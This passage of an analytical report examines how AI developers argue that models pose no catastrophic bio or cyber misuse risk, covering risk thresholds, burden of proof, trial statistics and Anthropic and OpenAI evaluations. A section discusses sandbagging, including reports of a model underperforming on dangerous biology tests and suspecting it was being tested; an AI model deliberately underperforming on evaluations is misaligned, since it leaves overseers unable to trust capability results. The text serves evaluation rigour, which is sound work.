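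Koessler and colleagues want companies to define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk estimates as a secondary input. To guard against artificially low estimates, they suggest asking separate assessors to judge separate stages of an attack. This should make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate, but each assessor would need to know what sort of actor reaches their stage. Otherwise, multiplying the figures would give the wrong result.

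A limit on added risk also depends on the baseline used to measure it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. A company that measures each release against the last could add slightly less than the limit every time, and after ten releases the total would be almost ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A baseline with a fixed date avoids both problems.

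Despite these difficulties, the total-risk rule states the right claim, and the one-step rule is usually the best way to prove it. Suppose the novice's chance at step 3 really were 1 in 100,000. With two attempts a year, novices could then cause at most 0.00002 attacks a year, however much the model helped at the other steps. The developer could be wrong about the number of novices by a factor of forty and still be below a limit of 1 in 1,000. The three rules compare as follows:

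| | Every-step rule | One-step rule | Total-risk rule (limit 0.001 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 1 in 20 at step 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails (adds 0.0085) |
| Trained actor | Passes if the cut-off is a fifth | Does not apply | Fails (adds 0.0071) |
| Novice, 1 in 100,000 at step 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes (adds about 0.000002) |

### How far the comparison with law goes

The law of elements helps to explain why ruling out one step can be enough, although no published work seems to apply it to AI safety cases. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime. Similarly, someone who claims that a model is dangerous has to show that the actor could plan the attack, obtain the materials, get the product made and deploy it. A safety case can succeed by ruling out any one of these steps, much as a student accused of stealing a bicycle can be cleared by showing that they owned it, without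 denying that they rode away on it.

But a defendant usually needs only to raise a doubt, while the developer has to prove the claim. The closest legal parallel is a reversed burden of proof, such as the one the House of Lords accepted in *Sheldrake* partly because drivers know best what they intended to do. A similar reason applies to facts about the model, which the developer can test more thoroughly than anyone else. It is weaker for facts about attackers because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they can do. It would make sense for governments to supply estimates of both, and for developers to assume the worse end of a plausible range when governments don't.

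Alternative routes resemble the means of committing a crime rather than its elements. Jurors can convict a robber without agreeing on the weapon, and evaluators can likewise agree that a novice would get the product made while disagreeing about whether the novice would make it or use a contractor. But a developer cannot show that the pathway is blocked by ruling out only one route, just as proof that there was no knife does not clear a defendant who may have had a gun. If a contractor would do the work, it is not enough to prove that novices fail at the laboratory bench.

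The comparison with a trial starts to fail on probability, because a trial is about one past event, while a safety case is about everyone who might use the model in future. A step that stops 95% of novices still lets one in twenty through. Clermont's weakest-element rule doesn't help here because it does not apply to predictions.

Justice Harlan justified the high standard of proof in criminal trials on the ground that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With catastrophic misuse, the worse mistake is releasing a dangerous model. By the same reasoning, a developer should need strong proof that a model is safe before releasing it, and much weaker proof that it is dangerous before having to hold it back. The developer also has options that a jury lacks, such as releasing the model only to vetted users.

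### How high the standard should be

Harlan's reasoning leads to a simple formula. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and causes a harm H if it does not, and that the probability of harm is q. Withholding the model brings neither. Release is then worthwhile only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

```
(1 − q) × B  >  q × H
          B  >  q × (B + H)
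          q  <  B / (B + H)
```

If the benefit and the harm are equal, q must be below 0.5, which matches the civil standard of more likely than not. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 11. If the harm from a model would be 1,000 times the benefit, q must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. In the running example, one attempt by a novice would add 0.4% and one by a trained actor would add 7%, so a single attempt by either would rule out release.

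The limit of 0.1% applies to the whole model, so the confidence needed in a claim about one step depends on what happens if that claim is wrong. Suppose the developer claims that step 3 stops every novice, but if the claim is wrong, a novice who finds a contractor has about a 3% chance of causing the harm. If only one novice ever tries, a 3% chance that the claim is wrong is acceptable, because 3% of 3% is just under 0.1%. If thirty try and the claim is wrong, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%, so the chance that the claim is wrong must be less than 0.2%. The developer therefore needs more confidence that a step is excluded when more people would exploit a mistake.

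Pathways also have to share the limit, so a developer with ten pathways cannot allow the full 0.1% for each. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same in total.

A limit of 0.1% is lenient by the standards of other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report yearly limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The formula would give similar figures if the harm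 were at least a million times the benefit, so its result depends heavily on a ratio that nobody has measured.

Measuring the benefit is especially hard. Maritime regulators have used companies' revenues, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. A company that calculated the limit itself would also set a lax one, because it can lose no more than it owns, however many people are hurt. This supports the view of Koessler and colleagues that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

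The formula also compares release only with never releasing, though the real alternative is often a delay. Suppose a model will be useful for three years, and three months' work on safeguards would remove the risk. Releasing it now gains only three extra months of use, a twelfth of the total, so the limit falls from 0.1% to about 0.008%. Many industries deal with this by setting two limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and between the two the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

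Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option against many possible futures. That may be better for choosing among safeguards, but a regulator would still need to decide how much risk is too much. The formula is good enough for a rough estimate. A developer that has a 5% doubt about its main claim and faces many potential attackers can use it to see that it falls far short of the standard for a catastrophe.

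### What current laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that sign may release a model only if they have found its "systemic risks" acceptable. These risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with large cyberattacks. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

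The Code requires companies to judge each risk and the overall risk, so the claim covers the whole danger rather than a single step. This resembles the total-risk rule, except that companies define risk levels mainly by what a model can do and may describe a risk in words such as "moderate". Companies must also leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, and give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

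Neither the rules on accepting risk nor those on the justification specify how sure the company must be. The strongest wording is in the preamble, where companies recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one lets them "conclusively" rule out the risk. But this wording only covers when a company may use a simpler method, not when it may release a model. The Code also has something like the every-step rule for companies that want to treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier one. The new model must not score higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

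California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must provide expert-level help in creating or releasing one. This definition covers which risks count, but the law does not require proof of safety, and developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model might pose those risks.

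New York nearly adopted a stricter test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The ban would have limited the risk from the whole model, but it would not have set how much proof developers needed. The governor negotiated changes, which became law in March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban and closely follows California's law.

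Both states do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer publishes the claim that novices cannot complete step 3, it needs reasonable grounds, but the claim does not have to be right.

Developers could set a firmer standard themselves, because both states require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In New York, a breach can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promised to be 99% sure of every excluded step would risk a penalty whenever it fell short. If it promised only "acceptable" risk, a breach would be hard to prove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the second version of Anthropic's policy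 used "acceptable levels" without defining it.

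## Judging the evidence for a single step

Laws and company policies leave the standard of proof vague, but a safety case still has to support its claim about a particular step, usually with test results. A reviewer can judge that support by tracing the claim from the danger it describes down to the tests and looking for possible flaws at each link. The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues helps with this because it states assumptions that developers usually leave out.

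### From a risk model to a test result

The template's main example concerns software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. In shortened form, the argument runs:

```
CLAIM        The model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
RISK MODEL   It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level
             of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and
             exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
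PROXY TASKS  It cannot do so on two sets of hacking puzzles.
SETTING      It cannot do so in an automated test that
             a human oversees.
RESULT       In that test it scored below the apprentice level.
```

Goemans and colleagues define "unacceptable" risk qualitatively because nobody can yet estimate the risk from frontier AI reliably enough to compare it with a numerical limit, and linking a test score to such a limit would suggest false precision. They also think the acceptable level depends on the model's benefits, which the template leaves for others to weigh. They acknowledge that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In practice, the developer decides how much help is too much by choosing the test score that separates a non-expert from an apprentice, so a reviewer should examine that choice.

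A risk model combines an actor, a type of attack and a target. There are too many combinations to test, so under the template, developers should test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. This assumes that a model which cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. A model with uneven abilities would defeat that assumption, and such models are common. Google DeepMind's tests, for example, found Gemini 2.0 Flash far better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. A developer can respond by also testing a few harder risk models and checking that scores fall as the difficulty rises. Goemans and colleagues mention a different defeater, that governments keep some attack methods secret, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

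The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or does not. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. Under the template, failure on either set is enough to dismiss the risk model. This is the one-step rule on a small scale, and it needs the same check for ways around the step. An attacker can skip the search by using a published flaw that the target has not fixed, in which case only the exploitation result is relevant.

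To set the passing score, the developer has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments with real people are the best evidence, though volunteers may be less determined than attackers. Experts' estimates can supplement the experiments. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the choice. They add that scoring skills separately may miss what a model can do when it combines them. A longer task that requires the skills together would help show this.

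Published thresholds can be hard to check. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe a test of Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic defined the danger level as a multiple of the score people achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25%, so a danger level five times as high would be 125%. This makes sense if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale's range.

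The developer also has to choose the test setting. In a human trial, people use the model to attempt the task, while in an automated test, the model works mostly by itself. Both matter, because somebody with technical skill could build an agent (a program in which the model acts by itself) that achieves more than they would by chatting with the model. The main weakness of a human trial is that the participants may not resemble real attackers, and the main weakness of an automated test is poor elicitation, which means the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability.

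Goemans and colleagues would make a limited elicitation effort for unskilled attackers and a thorough one for skilled attackers. The limited effort is risky because a novice can download tools that experts have built. A thorough effort tries many prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tunes it on examples. Testers continue until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. They should keep transcripts so that an independent reviewer can check this. Even so, other people may have found better methods and kept them private, and a state may have data on software flaws that the testers lack. To allow for this, the template sets the threshold low enough that a modest later improvement would not make the model dangerous.

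The remaining possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it and considered it less relevant to misuse. Newer evidence makes it harder to dismiss. Claude Mythos 5.2, from Anthropic's most capable line of models, voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That doesn't show that the model fails tests on purpose, but Anthropic also found that a version of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks even with its safeguards removed. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but a reviewer should still check how many of the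 failures in a test were really refusals.

By April 2026, the example claim in the template was no longer true of the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability.

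### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model attempts a proxy task 30 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
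        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),  or roughly 3/n
```

| Trials with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

In the running example, the one-step rule worked well when the novice's chance at step 3 was 1 in 100,000. No human trial could confirm a figure that low by counting failures. The developer would need another reason to believe it, such as evidence that the step requires a skill novices cannot learn in the time they have.

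One success in 30 trials raises the limit from about 10% to about 15%, so a developer should not dismiss a lone success as a fluke.

The formula assumes the trials are independent. If a model attempts each of ten puzzles 30 times, that makes 300 runs but only ten puzzles. Suppose the model can reliably solve one in ten puzzles of this kind and always fails the rest. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it can solve none of the ten puzzles, in which case all 300 runs would fail.

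Even a true success rate of 1% may not be reassuring if an attacker can easily try many times. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

### From the proxy task to the real step

The calculation puts an upper bound only on the model's success rate on the proxy task under the test conditions, however many times the model fails. The real step may be harder, for example because it takes practical skill, or easier, because an attacker can spend months on it, ask other people for help and choose the weakest target. The safety case therefore needs the further premise that a model able to help enough with the real step would have passed the proxy task, and repeating the test does not support that premise.

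A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of passing the test, and a harmless one always fails. The missing 20% covers both a badly chosen task and poor elicitation. If a reviewer thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a failed test reduces it to about 2%:

```
      0.1 × 0.2
---------------------  =  0.022
0.1 × 0.2  +  0.9 × 1
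```

The result depends on how suspicious the reviewer was to begin with and on how good the test is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous, before the test | After it fails a test that catches 80% of dangerous models | After it fails a test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 60% | 23% | 43% |

This helps explain the AI Security Institute's warning that inability arguments weaken near the danger level. If the previous model only just failed, a reviewer has good reason to start nearer 60% than 10%, and the same failed test then leaves ten times as much doubt. The institute adds that near the threshold, people become less sure that the test measures the real ability, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model is not sandbagging. Each doubt also lowers the reviewer's estimate of how likely the test is to catch a dangerous model, which moves their remaining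 doubt towards the 43%.

According to the institute, a developer that moves on to safeguards will usually still need to claim that the model is unable to do certain things, such as cause the harm intentionally.

### Knowledge tests after models overtook the experts

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. The most common method was a set of questions that a computer can mark. Such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

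Knowledge tests can help to rule out a capability, but only while models do badly on them. A low score is reassuring because an attacker who relied on the model would need much of the knowledge being tested. Making a weapon takes a lot more than answering questions, so a high score is hard to interpret.

Ho and Berg found that models scored almost perfectly on most of the published tests. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which they considered the most informative of the common ones. Its questions are about fixing problems in difficult laboratory work, and its designers tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Other tests were less realistic. In one, the model has to spot artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker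 could look up the correct version.

Models have since far outscored the experts on the virology test as well. Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Mythos Preview, then 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. The company considers any score at or above the experts' average notable, so all four scores qualify. A developer can no longer use the test to argue that a model lacks the knowledge, and a difference of a few points doesn't affect the safety case.

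These models may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that language models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

A low score can also be uninformative. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the marking may reject valid designs and accept some that would not work, so the low score is not good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

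On two longer virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Based on all these results, the company concluded that the model may have crossed its lower threshold, CB-1, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For that threshold, Anthropic now relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to help.

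### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic still makes an inability argument for its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Its 2026 tests of the Mythos models are among the most detailed public evidence for such a claim. The tests depend heavily on human judgement, partly because biological ability is hard to measure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes biological risk as harder to observe and measure than cyber risk.

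For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic asked over a dozen biology experts and two chemistry experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The experts rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Anthropic had decided to treat CB-2 as a serious possibility if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

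The company also ran two trials with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. In one trial, ten biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help. Even one credible plan that the model had clearly improved would have counted as notable, but the graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

In the other trial, participants tried to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology task. The graders looked for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered fewer than 1.8 mistakes notable. The best protocol had two mistakes, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

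In June, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The April version of the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic had already acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models gave significant help just by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold. For Mythos 5.1, the question is now whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

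The new wording is clearer about what would count as crossing the threshold, and it fits what Anthropic said it had meant. It also makes it easier to support the claim that a model is below the threshold. A model that greatly speeds up a capable team but still leaves it needing the specialist is now plainly below, which would have been open to dispute under the old wording. When a developer reports that successive models have all stayed below a threshold, a reviewer should check that it was the same threshold each time.

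The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it similarly to Mythos 5. The biologists' median rating was again 2. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The model did much better on automated tests. In one, it had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Its average score beat at least three quarters of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat all of them.

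Anthropic treats these automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision, so passing them did not settle the matter. Its conclusion rests on four weaknesses that the human testers reported:

- The model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new.
- It made over-optimistic plans and went along with weak ones until somebody challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited.
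- It gave guesses as if they were firm figures and ignored practical limits such as laboratory space.

Better prompting reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

### How much the finding can bear

The expert panel in April was large enough to support the claim about biology. If a third of all suitable experts would have given Mythos Preview a 4, the chance that a random dozen would include none of them is below 1%. For a panel of three, like the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, that chance is about 30%. The evidence on chemistry is thin because the panel was so small and because one chemist disagreed sharply with the other two. The trial with ten plans has a similar weakness, because ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

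One exercise produced evidence against the finding. Frontier Design Group asked five biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. According to Anthropic, the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result matters because CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, but the plant disease specialists were not necessarily world-leading, and five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

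The budget for the RNA test may also have been too small to show the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens from the newer model cost between $8 and $40, which is probably less than a participant this skilled would earn in that time. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in another version of the test, in which Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight graded reports from earlier attempts. The reports may have helped more than the extra budget, so a fair check would increase only the budget. Still, the model had already passed the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks on this test, and the case that it falls short of CB-2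 does not depend on the result.

A flaw in the human testing is more serious. Participants generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that the four weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. The company saw similar weaknesses in the final model but says the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. Because the panels and the exercises mostly used the same earlier version, their results could all understate the final model's abilities.

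Outsiders took part in much of this work as experts, graders and organisers, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked its conclusion about weapons. Anthropic did have the evaluation group METR examine Mythos 5.1 for a different threshold, on automating AI research, and published METR's findings. A similar check would be more valuable for CB-2, because readers cannot reproduce the experts' judgements from published scores.

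Despite these gaps, the finding is probably right. The experts criticised the same two weaknesses, a lack of new ideas and poor judgement, in April and again for Mythos 5.1, and people with different levels of expertise noticed them. But the evidence would not be strong enough for a model without those weaknesses, or for a claim that needed 99% confidence.

The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were a little closer to the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of a larger exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how new its ideas were. Help Net Security reported that the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and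 METR had tested the model before its release.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2 but asks what result would have changed the verdict. Anthropic answered that question in advance for its April panel, when it specified how many experts would have to give a 4. A reviewer should expect the same for every test that supports the claim. The graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work done with Mythos 5.2 if they did not have the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Unless the company decides beforehand how many days would be too many, it could explain away 30 as another modest improvement.

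## Handling evaluations that test only part of the chain

Even good evidence about one step leaves the other steps untested. How much the untested steps matter depends on where the tested step falls in the pathway and how the model performed on it.

Suppose the testers in the running example examine only step 3, getting the product made, and the model fails on both routes. If step 3 is a bottleneck for novices, that failure can rule out the pathway for them without tests of the other steps. If the model passes, it may still not be dangerous, because novices may fail to obtain the materials, but the developer can no longer rely on step 3 and has to find another step that stops them.

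A result at step 1, planning, would settle little either way, because planning is not the step that stops novices.

An untested step therefore matters when the developer has not yet found a step that the actor cannot complete, or when the developer has to estimate the total risk, which requires a figure for every step.

### Four ways to treat an untested step

The simplest way to handle an untested step is to assume that the model makes the actor certain to succeed at it. If nobody has tested deployment, the novice's chance of success at that step rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of causing the harm doubles from 0.00525 to 0.0105. If the developer also assumes full help with planning and materials, the chance of causing the harm rises to 0.05, the limit set by step 3.

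Assuming that the actor's chance of success at an untested step is 1 needs no evidence and cannot understate that chance. The assumption barely weakens the safety case when another step is firmly out of reach. When no other step is, it makes every model look dangerous, including one that gives no help. The developer must apply it only to the actor who has the model, because setting the chance to 1 both with and without the model would hide any help the model gives at that step.

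A developer can instead infer the result from a related test. This is reasonable when the two tasks need the same skills, but similar-looking tests can give different results. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench both test whether models can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Someone who had seen only the ProtocolQA scores would have thought the models about equally good. Google DeepMind's uneven cyber results are another reason for caution. It is safer to infer from a related success that a model can do the untested task than to infer from a related failure that it cannot. The safety case should name the test, state the assumed link between the tasks, and give any evidence for that link.

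Outside evidence, such as historical cases, can cover steps that are too dangerous to test. Historical cases reflect the shortages and mistakes of real attempts, but there are few of them and they support different conclusions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The anthrax letters of 2001, which a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent, killed five people. Neither case involved AI, so they are better evidence of what an actor can do unaided than of what a model adds. The safety case should date each example, describe the actor, and say what has become easier since.

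Finally, the developer can ask experts to estimate the chance of success at any step. They need to understand both the step and the model, and few people know both well. The safety case should record who the experts were, what they knew about the model, how far they disagreed, and how accurate they have been on similar questions.

Whatever the treatment, a short entry for each untested step lets a reviewer see what it does to the argument:

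```
STEP         4: deploy the product (actor: novice)
STATUS       Untested
TREATMENT    Assume full help: chance of success 1, not 0.5
EFFECT       Novice's total rises from 0.00525 to 0.0105
RELIED ON?   No. The argument rests on step 3.
REVIEW IF    Somebody finds a way around step 3
```

The "relied on" line matters most. A developer cannot assume that the model fully helps an actor with a step and also claim that the step stops the actor. If the argument depends on an untested step, the developer has to support the claim with a related test, historical evidence or expert judgement, and the reviewer should judge that support as strictly as a test result.

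### OpenAI's claim about o1-preview

In a 2024 dispute, the main claim had to rest on related tests. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that September and rated its risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium" because it could help experts plan. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could help people with only basic training create a known threat, and would have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI argued that novices would need hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

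The company was preparing a hands-on laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before the study was finished. In its place, OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, near-final version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 57% | 74.5% (final version 81%) | About 79%, with internet search |
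| Unwritten know-how about making pathogens | 66.7% | 69.1% | Not reported |
| Planning DNA cloning | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

Luca Righetti, then at Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the tests, argued that the tests did not support the claim. A test can rule out help to novices only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as the experts. On the know-how test, nobody could tell whether a score of 69% was a failure, because OpenAI had not published an expert score.

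Only the cloning test showed a clear gap, and it was the least relevant of the three. Its designers wanted to measure help with professional research, and some weapons need no cloning. The model also had to answer in one go, without the software the experts used. The US AI Safety Institute later gave models such software and saw no clear improvement, though Righetti thought better set-ups might still exist.

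A model that fails by itself may succeed with a person's help. OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% on a longer written biology test when working alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o. In a later report, GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself, although OpenAI may have changed the questions between the two reports.

Righetti was right that the tests left open whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he did not claim that it was. Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's conclusion was probably correct, since stronger models gave novices no large advantage in a laboratory in 2025. But OpenAI did not have this evidence at the time, and a developer cannot count on later results to support its conclusion.

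OpenAI has since made ProtocolQA harder by asking models to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. In early 2026, its GPT-5.3-Codex model scored about 44% on the test, against 54% for experts. Los Alamos researchers (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) published a pilot study in which ten novices did a basic laboratory task with or without an AI model. It found no significant difference, but a study of ten people was unlikely to detect one. By then OpenAI had stopped relying on the claim about novices and was treating GPT-5 as if it had reached the "High" threshold.

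### Starting from the hardest test

A few months before that dispute, Righetti had argued that companies were designing tests in the wrong order, starting with easy ones and making them harder whenever a model passed. Failing an easy test is reassuring, but passing one proves little, because sceptics can always point to a part of the real task that the test left out. Models might therefore pass every existing test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

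Righetti proposed starting from a test that would convince the sceptics. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a basic laboratory, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills. A trusted team could take over the most dangerous steps. Evaluators could then simplify this design as far as cost and ethics required, knowing what each simplification left out.

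The proposal doesn't specify what result should cause alarm. Righetti asked whether the threshold should be 5% of participants succeeding or 50%. If participants did well both with and without the model, the danger would be real but not caused by the model, so safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

A whole-chain test is most useful for showing that a danger exists, since the danger requires every step to succeed. A developer can still rule a danger out with a much cheaper test of one bottleneck, as long as models fail it. Righetti's argument has become stronger because models now pass most of the cheaper tests.

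### The Active Site trial

The closest thing so far to Righetti's proposal is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which Righetti helped to lead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

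Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and the general use of language models. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence for building a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm each sample came from.

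Four people in the language-model arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the difference follows from the sizes of the two arms:

```
Difference       4/77 − 5/76  =  5.2% − 6.6%  =  −1.4 points
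Standard error   √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76)
                 =  3.8 points
95% interval     −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8  =  −8.8 to +6.1 points
```

Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points. Both intervals exclude the increase of about 22 points that they designed the trial to detect, but not an increase of six points, which would nearly double the novices' success rate. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

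A safety case may have to rule out much smaller effects. In the running example, the model raises the novice's chance of causing the harm from 0.1% to about 0.5%. A trial with the same statistical standards would need roughly 3,000 people in each arm to detect that increase.

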